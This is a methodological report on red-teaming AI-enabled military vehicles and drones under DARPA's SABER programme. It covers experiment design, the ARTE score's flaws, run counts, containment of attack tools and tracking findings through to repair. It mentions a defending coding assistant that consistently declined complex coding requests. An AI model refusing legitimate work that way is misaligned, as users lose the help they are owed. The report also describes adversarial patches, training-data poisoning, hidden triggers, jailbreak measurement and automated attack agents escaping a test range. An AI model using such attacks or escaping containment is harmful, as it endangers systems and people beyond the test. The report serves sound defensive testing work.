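The change of season between experiments could also affect the results, which DARPA's public documents don't discuss. DARPA told bidders to assume that the vehicle series would take place on the West Coast, which points to Seattle. Seattle has about 16 hours of daylight in late June, when it is usually dry, and fewer than nine in late November, when it rains a lot. If the vehicle drives more slowly in November, some of the difference may come from wet ground and poor light. According to the slides, the Blue team's own experiments will also use increasingly difficult terrain, which would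 lower the speed further. Comparing attacked speeds in June and November therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of the attacks, so the team has to repeat its unattacked runs at every experiment, on the same ground and at the same hours as its attacks.

The drone series has a different problem with its baseline. Its first experiment allows only existing tools, but by then the red team will have been using SABER's new ones for about seven months, most recently a month before the experiment. If those tools count as existing, the baseline will be higher and later improvements will look smaller. If they don't, the operators must set aside tools they know well and work as if they had learned nothing from them. DARPA could avoid the ambiguity by running both versions for a few days each and publishing which one it used as the baseline.

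### What the red team knows and who is watching

Because DARPA grants no access in advance, the exercise also tests whether the team can break in, and one hard-to-crack password could take up most of a week. If the team never reaches the model, the exercise will show that access was hard to get, but not what an attacker with access could have done.

In cyber testing, a white card is a note from the exercise's controllers that grants the attackers a step they haven't completed. Under the manual, reports should mention any use of white cards. A SABER team could try for two days to copy the model's weights and, if it failed, receive them by white card on the third. The report should then state separately that the attackers did not get the weights in two days and that, with the weights, they slowed the vehicle by a certain amount. Combining these results into a single figure would suggest either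 that the attack was harmless or that the access was easy.

DARPA can also vary the access level on purpose to show the owner which secrets are worth protecting. Suppose a patch slows the vehicle by 30% when the team has the weights and by 28% when it can only watch from a distance. Spending more on guarding the weights would do little to stop that attack. If the second figure were 3%, guarding the weights would be one of the best defences available.

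The red team and the blue team don't exchange information during an experiment. If they did, the blue team might adjust the vehicle halfway through the week, and the red team might learn things that an enemy could never find out. Keeping them apart suits an operational assessment, which tries to predict what an enemy would be able to do. For developmental tests, the manual recommends that testers use adversarial tactics collaboratively, because test time is short. Collaboration suits these tests because developers want to find as many faults as possible before the design is final.

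Because the teams don't communicate, the red team may believe its attack stopped the vehicle while the blue team is replacing a faulty cable. A neutral controller who can see both teams' logs could void such a run within minutes. DARPA's public documents don't mention one, and the government team that plans the exercises also carries out the attacks.

Stealth is another variable. A bidder asked DARPA whether it mattered if an attack was hard to detect, and whether the Blue team would actively defend its systems. DARPA replied that it would experiment with "stealthiness" in both exercises, but didn't answer the question about the Blue team. A large, bright patch may slow the vehicle more than a subtle one, but it would work only until somebody noticed it and picked it up.

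Stealth is difficult to measure in a scheduled exercise because everyone knows an attack is coming, and operators who expect trouble will notice more of it than a tired crew on an ordinary patrol. The unattacked runs also help here, provided nobody tells the operators which runs they are. Suppose the operators report an attack in 15 of 20 attacked runs and in 12 of 20 unattacked ones. They caught 75% of the attacks but also raised false alarms in 60% of the unattacked runs, so their reports are only slightly better than guesses.

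The operators also matter because the red team's results include its effect on the human supervisor. In the Fort Knox demonstration, according to OKDiario, operators followed the four vehicles from a room, received each detection as a cropped image and had to approve any shot. An attack that filled the terrain with false targets might not slow the vehicles at all. But a supervisor who had to reject a false image every ten seconds might miss a real target, even if each rejection took only a few seconds.

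Supervision can also hide an attack's effect on speed. If a patch makes the vehicle crawl and the supervisor takes over after 20 seconds, the run's average speed may look almost normal. The team should log every intervention, with its time and reason, and report it beside the speed. It also helps to use the kind of people who would supervise the vehicle in service, as the manual recommends. An engineer who built the perception software will recognise its mistakes much faster than a soldier with a month's training.

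### More combinations than the range can hold

Varying access, stealth and light soon produces more combinations than a team can test. For example, three types of attack (a printed patch, a device that disturbs a sensor, and poisoned training data), four access levels and two light conditions (day and night) make 24 combinations. Testing each one five times would take 120 runs.

At 30 minutes each, 120 runs take 60 hours of driving, or seven and a half eight-hour days. The seven-day plan above has only five days of driving, enough for 80 runs, and 20 of those are unattacked. That leaves time for 60 attack runs, half of what the team wants. Doing fewer runs per combination would make each result less reliable, as the next section discusses, so the other choice is to test fewer combinations.

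A fractional design tests a chosen part of the full set of combinations. In the example below, the team tests every attack at every access level, but tests each pairing only by day or only by night. This halves the number of combinations to 12, and each attack gets two day cells and two night cells.

| Attack | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box | Hidden-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | Day | Night | Day | Night |
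| Sensor disturbance | Night | Day | Night | Day |
| Poisoned data | Day | Night | Night | Day |

The plan fails when the effect of one factor depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction, even though it looks balanced. Suppose that access, meaning how much the team knows about the model, makes no difference to any attack. The patch halves the vehicle's speed by day and does nothing at night, while the other two attacks reduce the speed by 25% in all conditions.

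From the results, the team would wrongly conclude that having the weights doubles the damage. The white-box runs show reductions of 50%, 25% and 25%, an average of 33%, while the grey-box runs show 0%, 25% and 25%, an average of 17%. The gap arises only because the team tried the patch by day with the weights and by night without them. A standard statistical adjustment for light doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that darkness affects every attack equally. After the adjustment, black-box access still comes out 23 percentage points ahead of hidden-box access.

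A fractional design saves time but hides some interactions, and SABER can't easily do without them. Its hypothesis depends on interactions, namely kill chains in which one vector makes another more effective. The team could instead use the same 60 runs to test only white-box and hidden-box access. Three attacks, two access levels and two light conditions make 12 combinations, and the team could still see all of their interactions. It would learn nothing about grey-box or black-box access that week, but it would know about that gap, which seems better than being confidently wrong about all four access levels.

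Some combinations are also unnecessary. A device that blinds a camera with bright light probably works the same way whatever the team knows about the model behind it. Testing it in one daytime and one nighttime combination, instead of all eight, cuts the full set from 24 combinations to 18, or 90 runs. An engineer who understands the attacks can often save more runs by removing such combinations than a statistician can by rearranging the table.

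Since SABER has four experiments in each series, the team doesn't have to answer every question in one week. It could use the two-level plan in the second experiment and, if the patch proves the most interesting attack, test it at all four access levels by day and night in the third. That would take 40 runs and leave 20 for new tools. But the patch may have improved by then, so a few of those 20 runs should repeat the old version. Repeating one or two attacks from the first experiment would also help, because if operators get better results with the old tools too, some of the improvement comes from practice.

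Two practical limits make field runs harder to schedule than the table suggests. Experimenters prefer to randomize the order of runs so that a change in the weather doesn't affect only one attack, but night runs have to wait until dark. Also, five runs on the same foggy night are closer to one result than to five. The team should spread the runs for each combination over several nights, even though this means spending more time moving equipment.

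The order of access is stricter, because testers can't unlearn what they learn from a model's weights. A single crew must therefore do hidden-box runs first and white-box runs last, when it has also had more practice. If its white-box attacks do better, either the access or the practice could be the reason. Two crews solve this if one has the weights from the start of the week and the other never sees them, but that requires more cleared people and strict separation between colleagues who share a toolkit.

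DARPA's slides mention a design-of-experiments approach but contain no plan of runs. They compare the ground vehicle and the drone by viewpoint, lighting, sensors, movement and the directions from which an attack can come. DARPA argues that because the two systems differ in these ways, methods that work on both should apply to new battlefield systems. An attack that succeeds on both would be encouraging, but two systems are a small sample from which to predict a third, such as a boat or a fixed-wing aircraft. If an attack works on only one, testers can't tell which characteristic was responsible, because all five differ between the vehicle and the drone.

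Testing poisoned data takes longer than testing the other attacks because the data has no effect until the developers retrain the model. The Department of War lets testers split a kill chain across several events if they collect the data as though it came from one event. A SABER team could plant altered examples in one experiment, give the developers two or three months to retrain as they normally would, and measure the new model in the next experiment. The team would also count it as a result if the developers filtered the examples out. It would have to keep the model trained before the poisoning so that it could test both models on the same course in the same week.

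### Containing the test

An attack that works on a test vehicle may also work on unintended targets. The plan should therefore schedule containment checks and name who is responsible for them, and the first attack should wait until the checks have passed. Under the manual, testers use a cyber range (an isolated copy of the networks) instead of a live system if there is a risk to safety, the mission or data. They must check beforehand that their tools won't cause unintended harm, unless the test is meant to be destructive. Programme managers have to pay for test articles that the testers can destroy or restore.

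The manual also exempts tests on a closed-loop range from the usual authorisation to operate on military networks and from the requirement to use a certified red team. This is sensible, since an attack confined to the range can't hurt anyone outside it. But a single forgotten connection would leave an uncertified team running attack tools on a live network, so somebody should test the isolation before relying on it.

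The four kinds of attack vector can escape in different ways. The table below suggests checks for each.

| Vector | How it could affect outsiders | Check before the test | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | A patch or decoy remains where other vehicles drive | Number every object and mark its position | Count the objects back in |
| Adversarial AI | A poisoned model or dataset reaches other systems | Cut the test pipeline off from the normal release system | Restore the clean copy and test it against the baseline |
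| Cyber | An attack tool follows a connection to an outside network | Try to reach outside addresses from inside the test network | Compare the network log with the list of approved targets |
| Electronic warfare | Signals disturb radios or navigation beyond the range | Measure the signal at the boundary, at low power first | Ask neighbouring users about interference |

The adversarial AI row is the easiest for a team with a cyber background to miss. A patch on the ground is visible and a network connection leaves a log, but a few hundred altered images in a data store look like all the others. Daigle reported that RACER's developers designed their software to run on any vehicle with suitable sensors. If SABER's target works similarly, a poisoned model that slipped out of the test pipeline could end up on vehicles that had never been near the range. The owner should therefore restore the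 whole data store and the model from the day 1 copy, rather than only delete the images the red team remembers planting, and then run a few unattacked trials to confirm that the vehicle drives as it did before.

Under SABER, material moves between networks at several points. The government team provides a shared network at each event, while the contractors develop their tools at their own sites and may bring their own equipment. A laptop that connects to the shared network and later to a hotel's breaks the isolation between the two networks. The simplest rule is to keep equipment at the range until the event is over and to move files in one direction at a time, with someone other than the sender checking them.

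Containment is harder when software chooses the next step. A human tester who reaches an unfamiliar computer can stop and ask whether it belongs to the exercise. An automated agent trying to find a route to the model may treat it as part of the route. A written "do not strike" list doesn't prevent this, even if the agent has a copy, because nothing enforces it. The network should block every address not on the approved list, including public sites from which programs download code. The agent should hold no passwords or keys that work outside the range.

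The team should then test these barriers with a harmless program that tries to get out by every route the agent could use. It should do this again whenever someone changes the network, since people often open a connection to fix a problem and forget to close it. During the test, any attempt to contact an address outside the approved list should automatically stop the agent and alert a person, because finding the attempt in the log at the end of the day would be too late.

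Even with DARPA's planned agent, which only recommends techniques, operators in a hurry will be tempted to approve recommendations without checking them, particularly late in the week with 20 runs left. Approval for any step that touches a network or transmits a signal should come from someone who has the target list in front of them and isn't responsible for finishing the runs. That person also needs the authority to stop the exercise without the red team's agreement, because the team may be reluctant to lose what could be its only week of range time for three months.

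## Measuring whether the red team is improving

If a red team slows a vehicle by 20% in June and by 25% in November, its tools may have improved, or it may have faced a weaker version of the vehicle's software or had good luck over a few runs. DARPA plans to track SABER's progress with ARTE (AI Red Team Effectiveness), a score for damage, time and cost. It has published neither the weights nor any results, so a worked example has to use invented figures.

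### How ARTE works

DARPA's solicitation gives the following formula, written here with w for the weights:

ARTE = 1 ÷ (wP·P + wT·T + wC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. For the ground vehicle, performance means average speed, so a vehicle that averages 5 metres a second normally and 4 under attack has a P of 0.80. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to between zero and one. The weights reflect how much damage, time and cost matter in the test setting and, according to DARPA's slides, sum to one. Since all three quantities are in the denominator, ARTE rises when attacks become more damaging, faster or cheaper. Its lowest value is 1, and it has no upper limit.

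The first experiment in each series sets the baseline. DARPA expects ARTE to exceed that baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth. The slides label the 20% target a "metric" and the other two "goals", which may mean that only the 20% target is a formal requirement.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for damage and 0.2 each for time and cost. The table shows a baseline and three possible next results.

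| Result | P | T | C | Weighted sum | ARTE | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.43 | n/a |
| Stronger attack | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.00 | +40% |
| Cheaper attack | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.00 | +40% |
| No attack | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.67 | +17% |

The stronger attack doubles the vehicle's loss of speed, from 20% to 40%, and also saves time and money. The cheaper attack does no more damage than the baseline but gets the same score as the stronger one. That score is defensible. More enemies can carry out an attack that takes half a day than one that takes six days, so a large saving matters to the vehicle's owner. But someone who sees only "ARTE rose by 40%" can't tell whether the vehicle now faces a more damaging attack or a cheaper one, and the two call for different responses.

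The last row, which is harder to defend, is a red team that does nothing. It leaves the vehicle at full speed, takes no time and spends no money, yet with these weights it beats the baseline by 17%, enough to meet DARPA's first target. Nobody would submit such a result, but it shows that a team can improve its score under this formula by giving up some damage to save effort.

### Choosing the weights

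The weights determine how the measures trade off against each other. At 0.6 and 0.2, lowering P by 0.1 is worth as much as lowering T by 0.3. If a T of one represents ten days, cutting the vehicle's speed by another tenth is worth as much as finishing three days sooner. Military operators can more easily say whether they would accept that trade than rate the importance of damage on a scale from zero to one.

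A higher weight on damage makes it harder to reach the targets just by cutting time and cost. With the baseline above and the remaining weight split equally between time and cost, doing nothing stops beating the baseline once the damage weight passes about 0.73. The team can no longer reach the 40% target through savings alone once the weight passes 0.63. To prevent the same for the 10% target, the weight would have to be about 0.87, which would leave so little for time and cost that they would hardly be worth measuring.

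Setting a minimum level of damage would be simpler. For example, DARPA could score time and cost only for attacks that lower P to 0.80 or below. It could then keep moderate weights without rewarding weak attacks.

The scaling matters as much as the weights. Suppose the baseline attack took six days and the faster attack half a day. If the maximum is ten days, T falls from 0.60 to 0.05 and ARTE rises by 40%, as in the table. If DARPA sets the maximum at 20 days, T falls from 0.30 to 0.025 and the same reduction in time raises ARTE by only 29%. Since DARPA will settle the scaling only after the baseline trials, its choice could determine whether a team meets a target, even if the team's field results stay the same. The weights may also change between the vehicle series and the drone series, so a score of 1.8 on one can't be compared with 1.8 on the other.

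It is best to publish P, T and C beside the combined score, along with the raw speeds, days and dollars, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can apply their own. DARPA seems to have intended something similar, because it describes ARTE as a way to reveal a range of workable trade-offs instead of a single best answer. Its slides also include a plot that would be more informative than the score, with P, T and C on separate axes and a boundary that should move towards zero from one experiment to the next.

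The formula has no term for stealth or for an attack's effect on the human supervisor, though DARPA plans to examine both. An attack that the operators notice within seconds can therefore score as high as one they never detect.

### Two oddities in the slides

1/ARTE, which the slides describe as "a proxy measure for operational security risk", is closer to a measure of how well the system resists attack. It equals the weighted sum, which falls as attacks get stronger. In the example, it drops from 0.70 to 0.50 when the red team finds its stronger attack. An official who read that number as risk would conclude that the vehicle had become 29% safer, just after the red team had learned to slow it twice as much. ARTE at least moves in the same direction as risk.

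Neither number fully measures risk, which also depends on how likely an enemy is to attack and what would be lost if the vehicle arrived late. A rise in ARTE doesn't necessarily mean the vehicle has become more vulnerable, because the red team may have only now found a way to use a weakness that was there from the start.

The other oddity is how the slides calculate P for the drone. The solicitation defines P using the same measure of performance with and without an attack, which for a drone would be its mission success rate. The slides instead divide the mission failure rate under attack by the success rate without one. The table compares these definitions for a drone that completes 90% of its missions when it isn't attacked. It uses the weights from the earlier example and keeps T at 0.60 and C at 0.50.

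| Mission success under attack | P in the solicitation | ARTE | P in the slides | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no effect) | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.11 | 3.49 |
| 70% | 0.78 | 1.46 | 0.33 | 2.38 |
| 40% | 0.44 | 2.05 | 0.67 | 1.61 |
| 0% | 0 | 4.55 | 1.11 | 1.13 |

Under the definition in the slides, more effective attacks get worse scores. P also exceeds one whenever the failure rate under attack is higher than the original success rate, although the solicitation requires P to be between zero and one.

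This is probably a drafting slip. The slides' matching entry for the ground vehicle is "minimize average autonomy speed", which is a goal, not a quantity that can go in a fraction. Whoever made the table may have written down what each team wants and then attached the formula to it. It would matter only if someone built the scoring software from the slides. DOT&E's *Quantitative Mission-focused Measures*, guidance from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, asks testers to provide explicit formulas where a requirement is unclear and to check that good scores correspond to the performance they want, a check that the slides' drone formula would fail.

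### Better tools or a different target

ARTE compares later experiments with a baseline, but the developers may have changed the system since the baseline, through retraining or in response to the red team's feedback. CSET similarly notes that red-teaming results for language models can change because of the model, its safeguards or the people on the red team. Separating these causes takes more than one comparison.

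The most direct way is to run the old and new tools on both the old and the new system. Suppose the team does this and measures these values of P.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Old tools | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| New tools | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The new tools are much better than the old ones. They lower P by 0.20 on the old system and by 0.15 on the new one. The developers' changes also helped, raising P by 0.10 against the old tools and by 0.15 against the new ones. Because these improvements nearly cancel out, a team that measured only its old tools on the old system and its new tools on the new system would see P move from 0.80 to 0.75 and conclude that months of development had achieved almost nothing.

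The change in ARTE is just as misleading. With the same weights, and time and cost held at their baseline values, the score rises by only 4% between the old pairing and the new one, well short of the 10% target. On the unchanged system it would have risen by 21%, enough for the 20% target. The score can also overstate the red team's improvement, as it would have if careless retraining by the developers had made the vehicle easier to fool.

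The table also gives two measures of how much better the new tools are, 0.20 and 0.15. The 0.15 figure is more useful to the vehicle's owner, because an enemy will face the current system. The 0.20 figure is a better measure of the toolkit's progress, because the developers' repairs don't affect it.

SABER's published plan doesn't include all four combinations, because it doesn't mention reusing the old tools or the old system after the first experiment. Officials want the vehicle exercise to produce baselines for both the blue and the red team, according to AFCEA, which publishes SIGNAL Media. These baselines would help show whether the vehicle's ordinary driving had changed, but not whether the vehicle had become harder to attack.

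A permanent team that has kept its old tools working can do better at moderate cost, if the owner also keeps a copy of the old software and model that still runs on the vehicle. If the old system no longer exists, perhaps because someone has replaced the cameras, the team can still run its old tools on the new system. In the example, that one extra result of 0.90 would have shown that the target had become harder to attack and that the new tools were worth having.

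The same crew should run all four combinations in the same week, so that differences in practice and weather don't distort the comparison. Repeating the old tools on the old system also measures the effect of practice. If P was 0.80 in June and the same tools on the same software give 0.74 in November, the operators have probably become more skilful, provided the ground and the light were similar.

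Competitions between red and blue teams raise the same problem. *ASTRA*, a system for attacking AI coding assistants, took part in a tournament against several defending teams. *ASTRA* (2025) compares its developers' new method in one round with their old method in the previous round. For requests about software security, one success rate rose from 22% to over 90%. Luck is unlikely to explain such a large increase, but if the defenders also changed their assistants between rounds, the increase would reflect both sides' changes. Testing the old method against the later assistants as well would separate the two effects.

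One of the defending teams kept a steady record because its assistant consistently declined complex coding requests. Similarly, a vehicle that always moved at 1 metre a second, whether or not anyone attacked it, would have a P of 1.00 and look perfectly secure, but it would be useless. This is another reason to publish the speed without attacks.

### What counts as one result

Two success rates may differ because the testers counted differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for jailbreaks, which get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. It argues that comparing two rates is meaningful only if they measure comparable things and each is accurate.

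Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is an earlier study that reported an 89% success rate for one method and 31% for another. The first method made 392 attempts at each request, and testers then picked the most promising response. The second produced one response per request. An attack that works only 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time, so the two percentages measured different things. When Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own version of the experiment, the chance of success on a single attempt stayed at about 20% across most settings, and most of the apparent gain came from repeated attempts.

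A vehicle team can't make 392 attempts outdoors, but a smaller number of attempts has the same effect. If a patch stops a vehicle on one run in ten, it will stop it at least once in ten runs about 65% of the time. "The patch stopped the vehicle" could refer to either result. The 10% figure matters to an enemy with one chance to ambush a convoy, while the 65% figure matters more to one who can leave patches on every road for a month. The team should choose the figure that matches the adversary it is imitating and use the same rule in every assessment.

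The ARTE solicitation also doesn't specify whether P should come from the average of all the attacks the team tried or from the best one. If it comes from the best, a larger toolkit will raise the score even when none of the new tools is better. Suppose five attacks all have a true P of 0.80, and the limited number of runs gives each measurement a typical error of 0.05. The lowest of the five measurements will average about 0.74, so a team that went from one such attack to five would appear to have improved by 0.06 through chance alone. To avoid this, the team can use some of its runs to pick the best attack and then measure that attack again in fresh runs.

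Accurate judging matters more for the drone than for the ground vehicle, because an instrument can measure speed, but somebody has to decide whether a reconnaissance mission succeeded if the drone returned with half its photographs blurred. Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors can create a difference where none exists. They describe two systems that attackers can defeat half the time, and a judge who judges 80% of the outcomes correctly on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. A red team should therefore write down what counts as a completed mission before the first flight, and have someone apply that rule without knowing which flights the team attacked.

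### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a drone completes 90% of its missions without interference and the red team hopes to show that an attack lowers this to 70%. The team needs two groups of flights, or arms, one with the attack and one without. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (the test's "power"). The usual formula for the number of runs in each arm is:

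n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 0.9 and 0.7, and p is their average, 0.8. The formula gives about 62 runs per arm, or 124 in total. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so smaller differences need many more runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives 356 runs per arm for telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

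These are large numbers for field trials, judging by DARPA's well-funded RACER program. DARPA counted more than 40 runs of about two miles each in its first experiment, in the spring of 2022. ExecutiveGov reported more than 55 runs in the third, which lasted three weeks and used a dozen vehicles. According to DARPA, those vehicles spent a total of 24.6 hours on the course. Overt Defense's *DARPA’s RACER Program Successfully Demonstrates Off-Road Capabilities for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes 30 runs in the fourth, in Texas, on courses of 3 to 10 miles. All of these reported totals fall short of the 62 runs needed for a single arm. RACER was testing long drives over difficult ground, so a red team could fit in more runs by using a short course, and drone flights may be quicker to repeat. Even so, 124 runs in a seven-day experiment would be ambitious, and they would answer only one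 question about one attack.

With 20 runs per arm, the team would have only about a 35% chance of detecting a fall in the mission success rate from 90% to 70%. It could reliably detect only a fall to about 50%. A series of attacks that all appear to fail is also weak evidence that the system can withstand them. *Physical AI* notes that 20 successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as 83%, so a drone that completed all 20 missions under attack might still fail one in six over a longer campaign.

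The team can save many runs by measuring how much performance changed instead of whether the mission passed or failed. A 2012 briefing from NDIA, a defence industry association, called the large number of trials needed for pass/fail testing "the binomial conundrum". It compared weapons testing to an opinion poll, in which 1,040 people give a margin of error of four percentage points, and noted that testers can't afford 1,040 trials. DOT&E likewise prefers continuous measures, such as the time a mission takes or the range at which a sensor detects something, because reducing a result to pass/fail loses information.

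SABER's ground exercise already uses a continuous measure, average speed. Suppose the vehicle's speed varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres a second. The table shows roughly how many runs each comparison would take, again with 5% significance and 80% power.

| Comparison | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| Mission success of 90% against 50% | 20 |
| Mission success of 90% against 70% | 62 |
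| Mission success of 70% against 60% | 356 |
| Speed of 5.0 against 4.0 metres a second | 12 |
| Speed of 4.0 against 3.75 metres a second | 160 |

For a vehicle that normally averages 5 metres a second, the last row is the difference between a P of 0.80 and a P of 0.75. A team that compared only those two values would draw the wrong conclusion from a gap that it probably couldn't distinguish from chance. The difference between 0.80 and 0.60 on the old system, which shows what the new tools can do, would take only about a dozen runs per arm to detect. The drone team should look for a continuous measure too, such as the share of the assigned area that the drone photographs, and report mission success beside it.

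All these figures assume that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous use. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs in each cluster and r is the correlation between them. If the team flies ten runs a night and results from the same night have a correlation of only 0.1, it needs 1.9 times as many runs, or 118 per arm instead of 62.

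Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The team does one run with the attack and one without it, over the same ground and within the same hour, then counts only the pairs in which one run succeeded and the other failed. Differences in weather and terrain largely cancel out. Pairing helps most when the two runs would normally have the same outcome.

The team can also stop early once the answer is clear, but only if it uses a test designed for early stopping. If it applies an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, its false-alarm risk rises to about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a sequential test for comparing two robot controllers that controls the error rate even when testers check after every result. Robotics researchers need such methods because people have to reset the scene between trials,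 so they typically run 10 to 60 trials per setting. According to *Physical AI*, sequential testing reduced the number of trials by up to 32%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to measures more detailed than pass or fail and validates it on simulated and real robots. These methods were developed for robotics, but red teams face the same statistical problem. A saving of 32% would cut 124 runs to about 84, which is close to a week's work.

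### Estimating what the team missed

ARTE doesn't reward discovery, so a rising score doesn't show how many weaknesses the team has missed. CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none remain. The overlap between two separate searches can still give a rough estimate of how many remain, as it did for the human and automated testers.

Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose Team A finds 12 flaws and Team B finds 10, with 4 in common. Since Team B found a third of Team A's flaws, its 10 findings probably represent about a third of the total:

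Total ≈ (A's findings × B's findings) ÷ findings in common = (12 × 10) ÷ 4 = 30

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain undiscovered. This estimate is very uncertain because the teams found so few flaws. One fewer flaw in common would raise the estimated total from 30 to 40, and one more would lower it to 24. A version of the formula corrected for small samples gives a total of about 28, with a 95% range that reaches up to 41, so the number still undiscovered could be anywhere from none to about 23.

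The method assumes that the system stays the same during both searches, so the developers can't repair Team A's findings before Team B begins. Someone also has to decide whether two findings are the same flaw. If Team A fools the camera with a patch and Team B fools it with projected light, they may have found one weakness or two. If a reviewer decides that two more pairs of findings match, the overlap rises to six, the estimated total falls from 30 to 20, and the number still hidden falls from 12 to 4. An engineer who understands the model should make these decisions before anyone calculates the total.

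The method also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 10 easy flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of 40 hard ones. Each team will find about 12 flaws, with about seven in common, and the formula will give a total of about 21 when the true number is 50. The estimate is therefore usually better treated as a lower limit than as a best guess.

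Independence is the hardest condition to meet for a team like SABER's, in which everyone shares one toolkit. Two crews using it will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. Suppose a system has 30 flaws but the shared tools can reveal only 15 of them. If the crews find 12 and 10 of those at random, they will have about eight in common, and the formula will give a total of 15. Together the crews have found 14, so they would report that they had missed one flaw when they had missed 16.

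The error goes the other way if the teams divide the work. If one concentrates on cameras and the other on lidar, they might have only one finding in common, and the formula would give a total of 120. For a useful estimate, both teams have to search the whole system, without sharing tools or notes until they have finished. The second team would probably have to come from outside, like the external testers that European banks must periodically use. For a military system, that team would also need its own clearances and range time, so a defence organisation might manage such a comparison once a year at most.

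The second team's findings also directly test the first team. In the example, Team A found 4 of the 10 flaws that Team B found, a rate of 40%. If it found 7 of 10 in a similar exercise a year later, that would suggest its coverage had improved, regardless of its ARTE score. With only 10 flaws, however, a rate of 40% is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%, so the team would need to combine results from several exercises before claiming progress.

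An owner who can't afford a second team could instead plant known weaknesses, for example by training a hidden trigger into one copy of the perception model, and count how many the red team finds. This gives an exact total to compare against. But the owner can only plant kinds of weakness they already know how to make, so a high score is little evidence that the team would find kinds of flaw nobody has thought of yet.

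## Turning findings into repairs and repeat tests

Red teaming only tries to measure security, as CSET points out, so a red team can find a dozen flaws in a vehicle without making it safer. Any improvement depends on what the vehicle's owner does about each finding and on whether anyone tests the repair.

### One finding from discovery to closure

Suppose a red team lays a printed sheet on a gravel track in August. The vehicle's terrain model labels the sheet as water, so the planner slows the vehicle while it searches for a way round. The average speed over 20 runs falls from 5.0 to 3.5 metres a second. A plain sheet of the same size lowers it only to 4.7, so the printed pattern accounts for most of the loss.

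An engineer who didn't design the sheet first reproduces the effect on the saved copy of the software. She then leaves out one part of the attack at a time. If it works just as well with an ordinary office print, or without the model's weights, more enemies could use it than the original finding suggested. She also feeds the recorded camera images to the model on a desktop computer. If the model still reports water, the developers can study the fault without a vehicle. If it doesn't, the cause may involve timing or another sensor, and they will need the whole system.

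The next step is to rate the operational consequence, which depends on the mission as well as the speed. If the vehicle drove a 6-kilometre supply run entirely at the lower speed, the trip would take almost 29 minutes instead of 20. That delay is a nuisance on a quiet road, but the vehicle could be lost if it has to cross open ground within 25 minutes. The red team can supply the measurement, but the unit that will use the vehicle should set the rating because it knows the mission. The unit should also consider how many vehicles share the model and whether a supervisor could step in quickly enough.

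The finding then needs one named owner with the authority and money to act. In this example, the perception developers could retrain the model, or the planner's developers could require the lidar to confirm water before the vehicle slows down. Without an owner, each group could reasonably expect the other to make the fix, and the problem could remain for months.

The owner can also decide to accept the weakness. Majumdar and colleagues note that organisations don't have to address every risk a red team identifies. Whoever accepts a risk should sign for it, give a reason and set an expiry date, because the reason may stop being true. For example, an owner might accept a weakness in August because the vehicle works only inside a guarded depot, but by spring the vehicle may be driving outside it.

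If the owner chooses to retrain the model, the red team should repeat the original attack, then try to adapt it to the new model. The operators should also drive the ordinary course again, including some real water, because a model that has learned to ignore false water may also ignore real water. Someone other than the developers should decide whether the repair has passed. After ten failed attacks in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Thirty failures in a row would lower that limit to about 10%.

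Once the repair passes, the team closes the finding and keeps the attack as a regression test. The team can run the recorded images through every new model, put a fresh print in front of the real camera before each release, and reserve field runs for the weaknesses with the worst consequences. If the attack works again, the team should reopen the finding under its old number so nobody mistakes a returning weakness for a new one.

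### The finding record

The record has to be complete enough for a stranger to repeat the test two years later. The table continues the same example.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | F-017, 12 August |
| Exact version | Terrain model file of 3 July, camera firmware 4.1, planner 2.8 |
| Attack and access | Printed sheet on the track; no model weights |
| Conditions | Dry gravel, midday, approach from the south |
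| Measured effect | 5.0 metres a second with no sheet, 4.7 with a plain one, 3.5 with the printed one; 20 runs each |
| Consequence | Serious across open ground, minor elsewhere (the transport unit's rating) |
| Owner | The manager of the perception software, by name |
| Decision | Retrain by 30 September; until then, the supervisor checks every report of water |
| Retest | Results for the original attack, the adapted attack and ordinary driving, with the effort spent on adapting |
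| Regression test | 500 stored images, the print file and the position of the site |
| Also affects | Two other vehicles with the same terrain model |
| Reopen if | The stored images fool a new model, or the camera changes |

The version field needs more than a product name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on an August update to its language models, describes two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in service at once. ChatGPT's paying users got the new version, while Codex, the company's coding tool, kept the July version. A fleet that receives its software in batches could also run two versions at once, possibly for months.

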